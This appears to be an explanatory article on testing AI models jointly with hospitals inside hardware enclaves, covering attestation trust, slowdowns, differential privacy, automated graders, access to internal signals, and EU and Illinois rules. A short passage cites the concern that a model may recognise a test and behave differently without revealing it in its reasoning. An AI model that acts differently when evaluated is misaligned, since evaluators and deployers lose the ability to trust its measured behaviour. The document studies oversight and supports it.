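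These cases suggest that the hospital should worry about software and settings before a device in the memory slot. The physical attacks were demonstrations by researchers, whereas the 2026 intruders took real customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had warned about debug modes in 2025. They advise that if a key server will release the weights to an enclave in debug mode, the developer should assume an attacker can also decrypt them outside the enclave.

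### When the developer owns the cloud

The collusion argument depends on the cloud company having no particular interest in the secrets it hosts. But in the Gemini trials, the cloud company was also the developer, and the evaluators were hiding their questions from it.

| Role | Test on an independent cloud | Gemini trials |
|---|---|---|
| Owns the model | Developer | Google |
| Has physical access to the machine | Cloud company | Google |
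| Builds the enclave's operating system | Cloud company or an outside project | Google |
| Verifies the attestation | Evaluator, using the chip makers' certificates | Google's service |
| Makes the processor and AI chip | Intel and Nvidia | Intel and Nvidia |

This overlap weakens both parts of the argument. Google had more reason than an unrelated cloud company to want the questions, and it could have obtained them with less help. If its verification service had approved a machine running the wrong software, AVERI would have had no independent way to find out, and neither Intel nor Nvidia would have had to take part. Nothing suggests that Google did this, but the trials' protection against deliberate misconduct depended mostly on Google.

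A hospital that ran the enclave on its own premises would create the opposite problem. The notes would stay in the building, but the hospital's technicians would have physical access to a machine that held the developer's weights. TEE.fail gives a developer good reason to refuse this arrangement, so the best host is a company that wants neither side's secrets.

There are fewer such hosts than one might expect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the major cloud companies that offer enclaves. All three build AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Testing Gemini on Microsoft's cloud would at least separate the roles of developer and host, but Google would have to put the model's weights on a competitor's machines.

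### How to rely less on any one company

Several measures would reduce the trust that a joint test requires:

- The parties can rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the model or the test data.
- The evaluator can check the chip makers' signatures with its own software, instead of accepting the cloud company's verdict.
- The cloud company can make every layer of its software reproducible and record each release in a public log, so that it can't quietly give one customer a different version.
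- Both sides can accept attestations only from particular machines in known data centres. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes evidence that a protected machine is in a real data centre, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation responsible for a machine should vouch for it.
- The developer's key server can refuse debug modes, withdrawn software and processors with known faults. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the server offline except when an enclave needs the key.
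- The companies that sell these services can pay for professional audits and reward people who report faults.
- The hospital can plant canaries among invented patient records and include them in the test. A canary could reveal a theft even when the attestation looked perfect.

Restricting tests to known machines would stop a forger with a server at home, but not the operator of the approved data centre. In the Gemini trials, Google would have been vouching for itself. The other measures, particularly an independent host, matter more in that case. None of these measures changes how existing chips encrypt memory, which will take new hardware.

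The hospital doesn't need all of these precautions for every test. If the developer will process its patients' notes under an ordinary contract anyway, even an imperfect enclave should reduce the risk. Secret questions meant for reuse justify more precautions.

### What the protection costs in speed

In 2023, Nvidia put the slowdown at less than 5% on the H100, which is now an older chip. That figure is little help in estimating the slowdown for large models spread over several chips. Some models in the TRUCE tests slowed down by more than 5%.

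The slowdown depends mostly on how much data moves between the main processor and the AI chip. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises the experience with Nvidia's Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs. Models that spent most of their time calculating ran at nearly normal speed, while work that involved many transfers slowed down more. If transfers normally take up a share *t* of the running time and protection makes them *k* times slower, the total time is multiplied by

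1 + *t*(*k* − 1).

Suppose protection makes data transfers take three times as long. A model that spends 2% of its time on transfers would then take 4% longer to run, but one that spends 30% would take 60% longer. A small model that fits on one chip needs few transfers once it is running. A server that is short of chip memory and keeps moving data in and out could spend a large share of its time on them. The slowdown could therefore vary widely on the same hardware, and a developer would have to measure it for its own model.

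Renting only some of a server's connected AI chips may be cheaper than renting them all, but it adds an unverified component. On Nvidia's Hopper, a customer using several chips had to take all the connected ones in a server, and nobody else could share the links between them. On the newer Blackwell B300, a customer can rent one, two, four or eight chips while other customers use the rest. The links are encrypted, but the cloud operator manages the switches that connect the chips. *The Serialized Bridge* points out that customers can check whether the connections are healthy, but the attestation does not yet cover the program that controls the switches or the routes it sets.

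The Blackwell measurements in *The Serialized Bridge* include directly linked chips but not networked servers. The largest models may need several servers, so neither these measurements nor Nvidia's 5% figure shows how much an enclave would slow those models.

Slower processing is unlikely to rule out a sealed environment for an occasional test. If an assistant takes 20 seconds to write each summary, 1,000 summaries written one after another take about five and a half hours. A 60% slowdown would add a little over three hours. But a developer protecting its live service in the same way would need 60% more machines every day.

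## How much a sealed test can say about the deployed system

People disagree about how useful an enclave's results are, even if nobody can break into it. The secrecy that makes both sides willing to take part also hides the failed cases from the company that may have to fix them. This matters little for a benchmark, where evaluators mainly want a score, but a hospital also wants to know why its assistant fails. Bucknall and colleagues note that the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2 was limited to benchmarking.

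### The hospital's test inside an enclave

Suppose the hospital picks 200 past patients and tests its discharge assistant in a rented enclave. A summary fails if it leaves out something a doctor considers necessary for safe aftercare and the checker doesn't flag the omission. This definition covers much more than allergies, so the failure rate is higher than in the earlier examples.

| Item | Where it comes from | Who can read it afterwards |
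|---|---|---|
| Weights, serving code and filters | Developer | Developer |
| System prompt, 200 patient files and checker | Hospital | Hospital |
| Draft summaries and the checker's warnings | The run inside the enclave | Hospital |
| Doctors' grades | Hospital, after the run | Hospital |
| Number of failures | Hospital | Both |

The enclave builds each request as the live product would, runs the model and its filters, and passes the draft to the checker. It then sends the encrypted drafts and warnings to the hospital, where two doctors grade each summary. *Artificial Authority*, a review of AI graders in healthcare, cites a study in which physicians took about ten minutes to evaluate each AI-written summary. At that speed, the doctors would need 67 hours in total.

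The doctors work outside the enclave, so its attestation covers the drafts but not the grades. When the hospital reports that 16 of the 200 summaries failed, the developer has to trust that count. That could become a problem if the contract ties a refund to the failure rate.

The hospital should also explain what the number means. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends that evaluators state why they ran a test, which risks it covers and the context to which its results apply. The hospital can state all three without revealing any patient's notes.

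### What the developer can do with "8% failed"

With 16 failures in 200 cases, the true failure rate is probably between 5% and 13%. The developer can compare this with a limit in the contract, or with the result for its next version. But it can't tell whether the model overlooked facts in the notes, the hospital's software never sent them, or a filter removed them. The developer might respond by making the model write longer summaries, which wouldn't help if the facts never reached the model.

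A Dutch hospital had a similar problem without using an enclave. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, doctors graded 292 summaries from a tool that the records company Epic had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The hospital could read the summaries but could not publish or change Epic's secret prompt, and it shared no identifiable patient data with Epic or OpenAI. The study did report that, of the 20 least complete summaries, ten lacked part of the clinical course, nine lacked the management plan and seven lacked some of the diagnostic findings.

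These counts are more useful to Epic than a single score, but Epic can't tell from them why the tool failed. The tool received only the laboratory and imaging results that staff had mentioned in their notes, so some of the seven summaries may have lacked findings that the model never received. The analysis also excluded six cases in which the tool produced no summary. A sealed test of the tool should count such cases as failures, because a doctor using it would have had nothing to sign.

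### Error categories and invented patients

The parties can agree in advance on categories that record both what kind of fact was lost and where. The hospital knows what its software sent and what came back, so it can separate facts that never reached the model from facts that were lost later. The developer's code can add a yes-or-no flag to each case, showing whether a filter changed the request or the draft. Each side would then know where to start work, without the developer reading any notes.

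Broader error categories are easier to agree on but explain less. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* counted inaccuracies, omissions and fabrications in ward-round records for poisoning patients. GPT-5.1 averaged 2.31 errors per record, including 1.45 omissions. Physicians averaged 1.38, including 0.68 omissions. A developer could learn from these counts that it should work on omissions, but not what causes them.

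The hospital can invent a patient whose notes produce the same failure, which gives the developer a case to experiment with. These notes contain no real patient's data, so the hospital can send them through the ordinary interface. If the assistant failed in eight of ten runs on the real notes but fails in only one of ten on the invented ones, the invented notes probably lack whatever caused the failure. The hospital can then restore features of the real notes, such as their length or the position of a sentence, until the failure returns.

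Inventing test cases takes skill, and an automatic program may produce cases that test something else. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted half of the last message in medical conversations to see whether AI models would notice that information was missing. Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened messages by hand and found that the models could still reasonably answer 14. Seven were writing or administrative tasks, for which caution about missing facts was the wrong test. An invented patient may also resemble the real one too closely. If the failure depends on a rare disease and an unusual treatment, those details alone could identify the real patient.

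### A reviewer who may read the failures

Alternatively, one person could read the 16 failed cases at the hospital under a confidentiality agreement and take away only a description the hospital has approved. This again requires trusting a person, which the enclave was supposed to make unnecessary, but the reviewer sees 16 patients' files instead of 200.

An engineer from the developer would be best at recognising the model's typical behaviour, and could ask the hospital to rerun a case in the enclave with one sentence moved or removed. An independent doctor would understand the notes better but might not know what to try. Either way, the hospital may struggle to find someone both sides accept. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Even if a confidentiality agreement stops reviewers from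 sharing documents, they could still remember how a rival solved the same problem.

For a serious failure, a reviewer seems the best choice, because a person can notice a cause that nobody had listed as a category.

### Automatic graders

A language model could grade the summaries inside the enclave, so nobody would have to read them and the attestation would cover the score. This would also save time. The grader described in *Artificial Authority* took 22 seconds per summary, or 73 minutes for 200, and its scores correlated with the clinicians' at about 0.82. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI grader sorted chatbot answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time.

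Graders do worse on other tasks. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six models as graders of German hospital documents. When the models chose the more complete of two discharge summaries, their agreement with doctors ranged from −0.06 to 0.39, where zero is chance, compared with 0.51 among the doctors themselves. The models reversed their choice in 17% to 34% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, and they tended to favour summaries written by AI.

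In the same study, the models looked for errors in letters to cancer patients. The most sensitive set-up caught 90% of the clinically harmful errors but had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, probably because it raised many false alarms. The least sensitive set-up caught 13%. Pakull and colleagues used only models with downloadable weights, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside commercial servers. An enclave might let a hospital use a stronger private model as its grader.

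But stronger models can be too lenient as graders. Afrasyab used four commercial models to judge whether medical answers showed enough caution. The models approved between 66% and 84% of a sample of 50 answers, while one independent clinician approved 52% and a second approved 70%. Part of the gap therefore reflects disagreement between clinicians. The graders also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that graders may also share blind spots with models from the same family.

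The hospital can correct for a grader's mistakes if it knows how often they occur. If the grader catches a share *s* of real failures and wrongly fails a share *a* of good summaries, a true failure rate *t* produces a measured rate of

*m* = *st* + *a*(1 − *t*), so that *t* = (*m* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good summaries would fail 11.8% of summaries when the true failure rate is 8%. The hospital needs doctors to measure these two rates, *s* and *a*. A random sample of 50 summaries would contain only about four real failures, too few to tell whether the grader catches 90% of them or 60%. The doctors would have to grade a larger sample, or one with extra failures added.

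### What a score can reveal about one patient

Suppose the hospital reports that 184 of 200 summaries passed. One patient then withdraws consent, and the hospital reports that 183 of the remaining 199 passed. Anyone who knows which patient withdrew can work out that this patient's summary passed. If the second count had still been 184, they could have worked out that it failed.

A count of summaries that omit HIV medication can reveal that a particular patient takes it. If the count drops from one to zero when a patient withdraws, that patient evidently takes HIV medication. The enclave can't prevent this, because both counts are results that the parties agreed to release.

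*Differential privacy* limits such leaks by adding random noise to each result. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the noisy result, and let *D* and *D*′ be two groups of patients that differ by one person. The procedure satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for every set of possible results *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including one patient can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a patient's summary had failed would be at most 73% sure after seeing the result.

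One patient can change the number of passes by at most one. To protect that number, the enclave can add noise drawn from a *Laplace distribution*, in which small values are common and large ones are rare. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 cases. That is 0.7 percentage points on 200 cases but 7 points on 20.

The privacy noise adds little to the uncertainty in the full test's score. At a true failure rate of 8%, random variation in which 200 patients the hospital picked already produces a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. For a ward with 20 patients, the standard deviation is 6 points from sampling and another 7 from the privacy noise, so the published score gives very little information about the ward's true failure rate.

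Repeated questions weaken the protection. If the developer could request the same count 100 times with fresh noise, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 cases, and rounding it would almost always give the exact answer. The ε values of separate releases add up, so ten releases at ε = 1 have a total ε of 10, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. To keep the total at 1, each of the ten would need noise with a standard deviation of 14 cases, which is 7 percentage points even with 200 patients.

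An enclave that deletes everything at shutdown can't keep track of past releases alone, so the hospital should therefore keep a running total of what the parties have released and refuse further releases when it reaches an agreed limit. The hospital can also use new patients for each test, so that no patient contributes to more than one release.

Reporting results in detailed categories also uses up the privacy allowance quickly. The Dutch study found 49 missing components in its 20 least complete summaries and sorted them into ten categories. One summary could count in all ten, so protecting the whole list at ε = 1 would require ten times as much noise on each count as protecting a single count. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 14, enough to obscure a count of ten. If each summary counted only once, under its most serious omission, the standard deviation could stay at 1.4.

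Only the copies of the results that go to the developer and the public need noise, because the hospital already holds the patients' records. The noise protects only patients, so the hospital still has to check separately whether a result reveals its prompt.

### Tools, searches and long tasks

The Dutch tool would be fairly easy to seal because it worked only from documents in the patient's record and could not search the internet or use other systems. Many newer products do both.

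A copy of the hospital's database inside the enclave is frozen, so the test would miss failures caused by a slow connection, a result that arrives halfway through the task, or a change by another staff member. Replaying recorded answers is even simpler, but it fails as soon as the assistant makes a query that wasn't recorded.

Outside searches also create a privacy problem, because a search that combines a rare disease, a drug and a patient's age may reveal to the search company whom the notes describe. The hospital could load a fixed collection of medical guidelines instead, but this would test how well the assistant reads those guidelines, not how well it finds the right page on the live internet.

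Tasks with many steps combine these difficulties. Suppose an assistant takes 50 steps to book follow-up appointments, order prescriptions and write to the family doctor. If each step independently has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the assistant will finish only about 60% of its tasks without one. The developer would learn that about 40% failed but not which step to fix. The enclave would also need simulated booking and prescribing systems that respond sensibly to mistakes, since a test must not send real prescriptions.

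Charnock and colleagues note that the 2024 enclave method required all parties to be online at the same time. This is manageable for a half-hour test but awkward for an agent that runs overnight.

For products like these, the hospital could run a sealed test of the parts that depend on secret material, then a supervised trial of the whole product. During the trial, a doctor would approve each action and the hospital would record every correction.

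### When to test again

Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about the model but lets evaluators and users confirm that they have the same version. This would help catch a developer that tests one model and sells another. Users still have to trust the developer to assign identifiers honestly, unless the live service also runs in an enclave and customers can check its fingerprint. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that works this way. The service's published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

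A fingerprint can't cover how people use the product. In the Dutch study, doctors graded the tool's unedited summaries, but in daily use doctors must review and edit each draft. Editing may remove many of the errors, but tired doctors may approve drafts too readily.

Some changes also happen inside the hospital, where the developer's version number can't reveal them. A reasonable retesting plan might look like this:

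| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model version, filter or serving software | The full set of cases |
| Edited system prompt or checker | The full set, with the old and new versions |
| New note template or records software | Recent cases written in the new format |
| New department or type of patient | Fresh cases from that group |
| Updated guideline | Cases that depend on it, plus a random sample of others |
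| No known change | A small sample every few months, plus a check on how often doctors correct drafts |

A retest should include the original patients, even if the hospital adds new ones. If failures rise from 16 to 24 out of 200, the developer, which sees only totals, might dismiss the rise as noise. The hospital has the individual results, so it can compare the old and new versions of the system patient by patient. It should first run the old version twice to learn how much its results vary between runs.

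### Reading the model's internal signals

A sealed test can measure what happens inside a model while it works, as well as the answers it gives. Some evaluators want these internal measurements partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

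*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to AI systems' internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that secure infrastructure can make deeper access possible. It also reports a gap between what is possible and what anyone has put into practice.

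*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a design to close that gap. The model runs in an enclave, and evaluators use a standard interface that gives them selected internal signals but not the weights. A second set of controls limits what can leave the enclave. The paper also describes three ways to host the system, each dividing trust differently between the participants.

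Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried out a similar design with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, a post on Tinfoil's website, list four kinds of access:

- *activation capture*, which copies the numbers passing between the model's layers
- *steering*, which changes those numbers to see how the model's behaviour changes
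- *expert routing*, which shows which parts of the model handle each piece of text, in models that use only some of their parts at a time
- *input gradients*, which estimate how much a small change to each piece of the input would alter the output.

These signals might help the hospital explain failures without showing anyone the notes. An evaluator could train a small program to detect whether the model's activations encode a patient's allergy. If they do but the summary omits the allergy, a clearer instruction might help. If they don't, the problem is probably in how the model reads long files. Nobody has yet reported using an enclave to diagnose a hospital assistant in this way.

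The same signals could help someone copy the model or work out its design, so it is important to control what leaves the enclave. A model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer would produce about 3.3 billion activation values while reading a 5,000-token patient file. At two bytes each, that is 6.6 gigabytes, and even one layer's output would reveal the layer's width. One yes-or-no answer for each of 200 patients adds up to 200 bits. The safest approach is to analyse the signals inside the enclave, release only short conclusions, and limit how many questions an evaluator may ask. Steering needs especially tight limits, because an evaluator who can choose both the change to the signals and the question can learn more from each answer.

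Pour Demain's trial shows that an enclave can run such measurements on a large model. It used GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and collected the signals with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use. The tool sends the chips instructions one at a time instead of replaying a recorded sequence, which creates many more encrypted messages between the main processor and the AI chips.

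Those percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. In the post's detailed timings, a task took 0.445 seconds without the tool or the enclave's protection, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. Measuring the model's internals inside an enclave therefore took almost five times as long as running the model normally outside one. This speed is acceptable for a few hundred test cases but too slow for a live service. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slower method only for the layers under study, but Pour Demain has left that for later work.

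GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial did not test whether the controls would stop someone from extracting a secret model. According to the ICML abstract, enclaves are ready for production use, but the layer that exposes and limits internal signals still has to be built and tested. A developer with its own serving software would also have to write its own version of the measuring tool, and evaluators would need a way to confirm that it reports the signals accurately.

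## Who would pay for joint testing and who can require it

Better enclaves won't help a hospital whose supplier refuses to take part. Some people who have run sealed tests think getting organisations to agree is already a bigger obstacle than the technology. Trask and colleagues write in their report on the Gemini trials that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review rather than slower computing. They base this on the 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2.

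That rehearsal is weak evidence about large models, because GPT-2 needs so little computing. The Gemini trials only partly support the claim, because they used a single chip and AVERI went ahead without being able to check all of Google's code. The parties accepted the risk from a technical problem instead of solving it, which made the technology look more finished than it was. Everyone had also volunteered, so none of these trials can show how long talks would take with a developer that saw little benefit in a test.

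*Frontier AI Auditing*, which shares several authors with the trial report, said in January 2026 that sealed tests would have to become significantly more efficient to be practical for leading models. Pour Demain has run a large model on eight protected chips, but the model's weights were public.

The claim about the bottleneck is more convincing when it is about cost. Suppose the hospital's test of 200 discharges uses 32 protected chips for five hours at $10 per chip per hour, for a total of $1,600. Doctors spend 67 hours grading the summaries, which costs $6,700 at $100 an hour. If lawyers and engineers on both sides spend 100 hours at $200 an hour, that adds $20,000. These prices are assumptions, but the chips would have to cost more than twelve times as much to match the lawyers and engineers. The estimate leaves out the developer's one-time cost of moving its serving software into an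 enclave, for which nobody has published a figure.

### What each side gains

A developer with 5,000 business customers has little reason to arrange a separate test with each of them. At 20 staff hours per test, testing once a year with every customer would take 100,000 hours, the work of about 60 full-time employees. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may have few people who know how to set up safeguards for outside testers, and that those people may have no time to spare.

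The developer benefits from joint testing because real records can expose faults that its own benchmarks miss, and buyers may trust a score more if the developer couldn't have seen the questions. But the developer probably gets most of this benefit from the first few tests in each field.

A national health system that spends $20 million a year on a model can make a joint test a condition of the purchase. A $50,000 test would add 0.25% to the bill. For a clinic that spends $20,000 a year, the same test would cost 2.5 times as much as the service, and the developer would lose little revenue if the clinic went elsewhere.

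Small deployers also have a reason to wait for someone else to pay. If the test would save each of 100 clinics $2,000 by exposing a fault in the model, it would be worth $200,000 to them together, but no clinic would buy it alone if it cost more than $2,000. They could split the bill, but a shared test would find only the faults they have in common, so each clinic would still have to check its own prompt and records.

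Buyers should also ask whether a secret test measures what they need. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Keeping benchmarks private brought most scores closer to customers' satisfaction but moved a few further away. The simulation is highly simplified and is meant to generate hypotheses, not predictions.

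### Who owns the result, and who is liable for a known fault

In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one party pays to rent the enclave, and the parties decide beforehand who will receive the result. They also need to decide what the recipient may do with it. The hospital may want to warn other hospitals about a bad result, while the developer may want to advertise a good one. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers and outside evaluators usually settle publication rights in confidential contracts negotiated case by case.

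If the developer can veto publication, the published score may mislead buyers even when every test was run honestly. Suppose ten hospitals each test the assistant on 200 discharges, and its true failure rate is 8% at every hospital. The best of the ten results would typically be about 5% by chance alone. If the developer allows only that result to be published, the product will look much safer than it is. A fair contract would let the hospital publish its own failure rate, or at least let both sides disclose that a test took place.

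A test also changes what each side knows. Suppose the hospital learns that 8% of summaries fail, keeps using the assistant, and a missing allergy then harms a patient. Under negligence law in many countries, organisations must take reasonable care against risks that they know about or should know about. The test result would make it hard for the hospital to argue that it had no warning.

The developer's position is less clear, because if it received only the number of failures, it would know that the product fails but not whether its model is the cause. A cautious lawyer might advise it not to receive the result, although ignorance would be a weak defence if a reasonable company would have looked. The parties can avoid some of this manoeuvring by agreeing on a maximum failure rate before the test. They can then specify in the contract who must suspend the product if the rate is higher, how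 quickly the developer must investigate, and who pays for the retest.

Outside testers worry about liability too. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors usually have far less money than developers and might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. It recommends limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against protection so broad that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable for harm within the audit's scope.

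### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer of that system. A hospital that builds its own assistant is both the system's provider and its deployer.

The model's provider must give system providers documentation of the model's abilities and limits. This must include the model's maximum input length, which could help a hospital avoid cutting a patient's file short. The Act doesn't specifically require the documentation to include how often a filter blocks clinical notes. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it and protect it against cyberattacks.

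*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's other duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. The system provider must make such a system comply, even if another company made the model. It must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate and secure. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the system before launch. Since the model is part of the system, this in effect requires the provider to test the two together.

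A system provider can meet its testing duty under Article 9 of the EU AI Act by testing through the ordinary interface. The article doesn't require an outside evaluator or a test that keeps each company's parts private from the other. Article 25 comes closer to requiring cooperation. Under it, a company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The two companies still have to negotiate the details, and a small provider will have little bargaining power.

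Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a list of questions for checking compliance, described in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. Their example is a hiring system that uses another company's model without retraining it. They warn that gaps in the model provider's information could prevent the system provider from gathering the evidence it needs. They have not yet tested the list empirically.

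The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It doesn't have to repeat the provider's test on its own records, even though the results could be quite different. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an AI agent that ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. An improved version did much better in that office but, at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and ordered live fish.

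The high-risk duties have also been delayed. National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit. According to Leaseurope, the duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

A discharge assistant would be high-risk under the Act only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment or had one of the uses the Act lists. A tool that only drafts a document for a doctor to check might meet neither condition, and then the Act would not require the hospital to test it before launch.

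### Outside evaluators under the EU code of practice

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give independent evaluators appropriate access to their models, along with enough information and time. Charnock and colleagues object that the code doesn't explain what "appropriate" means in practice, so they proposed three levels of access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers must use outside evaluators only if they can find qualified ones. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code by January 2026. The code covers large-scale dangers from the model itself, so a hospital can't use it to demand a joint test of its assistant.

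### Illinois audits from 2028

Illinois has gone further than the EU by making outside audits compulsory. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Large developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to comply. California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require these audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

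The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act's safety rules, including its own published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for this, but can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

This is an audit of the developer's safety practices, not a test of a deployer's product. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful supervision, or escaping control. Leaving allergies out of discharge summaries would not qualify, however many patients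 it harmed. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

| Rule | Who must act | What it requires | Does it require a test of the combined system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model provider | Documentation; evaluation of models with systemic risk | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System provider | Testing before launch, risk management and records | Yes, but not a mutually private test or one run by an outsider |
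| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Access, information and time for outside evaluators | No |
| Illinois Act | Large developers | A yearly independent audit of compliance | No |

Illinois may also struggle to find enough auditors. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on a profession that doesn't yet exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of leading models.

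### Regulating the companies that adapt models

Lawmakers could also put more duties on the companies that build on other firms' models. Williams and colleagues suggest that such a company might have to test its modified model for new dangers and report incidents. But these companies are many and varied, and the smallest would find it hardest to afford complying with new rules.

Lawmakers could instead require the original developers to limit risky modifications. That would involve far fewer companies, but developers might respond by banning useful changes. A regulator would also have no direct way to act if the developers' controls failed. The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance or clarify how existing liability law applies.

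Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing some duties on original developers as new regulation arrives. They would directly regulate companies that adapt a model only if those companies could still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Their proposals cover companies that modify a model, including by building software around it, but not those that use one unchanged for a specific purpose. A hospital that adds a prompt and a checker could fit either description.

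The hospital's situation supports their caution about direct regulation. If a law required the hospital to find faults in the combined system but gave it no right to the developer's help, its responsibility would increase without any improvement in its access.

### Who should pay the auditor

When a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may go easy on it to win more work. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares this with the "rubber stamping" in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. In other fields, an auditor is commonly considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. There are only a few leading AI developers to work for, and an auditor with five equally large clients would get 20% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

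The framework proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, that lead auditors own no shares in the company they examine, and that a separate body oversee the auditors. Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry-wide levy could pay for the work instead of the audited company, but there is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and the framework doesn't recommend one. According to MINT Lab, Miles Brundage, the framework's first author and the leader of AVERI, has suggested pooled industry funding or a rule that "auditees can pay but not select".

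The Illinois law is weaker than Brundage's rule. It bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the findings. But the developer still selects the auditor and can choose another one the next year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also defines four levels of confidence that an audit can justify. At the first, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses particular systems. At the second, the auditor gets more private information and looks more broadly at the company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception. The paper recommends the first level for leading AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

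The framework does not directly address deployers, but the payment problems it describes apply to them too. A hospital that pays for a test may want the system to pass so that it can launch on time. A tester paid by a group of hospitals would depend less on any one of them.

### Standard contracts or new laws

If negotiation is the main cost, a standard contract could help more than another law. Let *F* be the cost of agreeing on terms and reviewing the test program, and *v* the cost of running and grading one hospital's test. If *n* hospitals each negotiate and review separately, they spend *n*(*F* + *v*) in total, compared with *F* + *nv* if they share the terms and the reviewed program. With *F* at $30,000, *v* at $10,000 and 200 hospitals, sharing reduces the total from $8 million to about $2 million.

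Some of what joint testing would need already exists. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreements with outside testers. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has issued a standard called AEF-1, which covers topics including access, conflicts of interest and payments that depend on results. The EU's AI Office can also recommend voluntary terms for contracts between system providers and their suppliers.

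A good standard contract would cover practical problems as well as secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers have changed models in the middle of a test, swapped in weaker ones at busy times without notice, and allowed testers too few requests. Some have declined to promise not to train on test material. Developers can also suspend the accounts of people who try to make a model misbehave, so the contract should explicitly permit such tests.

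A shared facility could save more. An independent host could keep an enclave running with software that both sides had already checked. The developer would install each new version once, and hospitals would take turns testing it with their own records and prompts. A small clinic could book a test without negotiating its own terms.

The weakness of this plan is that nobody has to join. A developer can refuse the contract or use its market power to set terms that suit it. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that pressure from customers and investors will have limits, partly because some developers may gain by cutting corners and others sell little to businesses. It recommends that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

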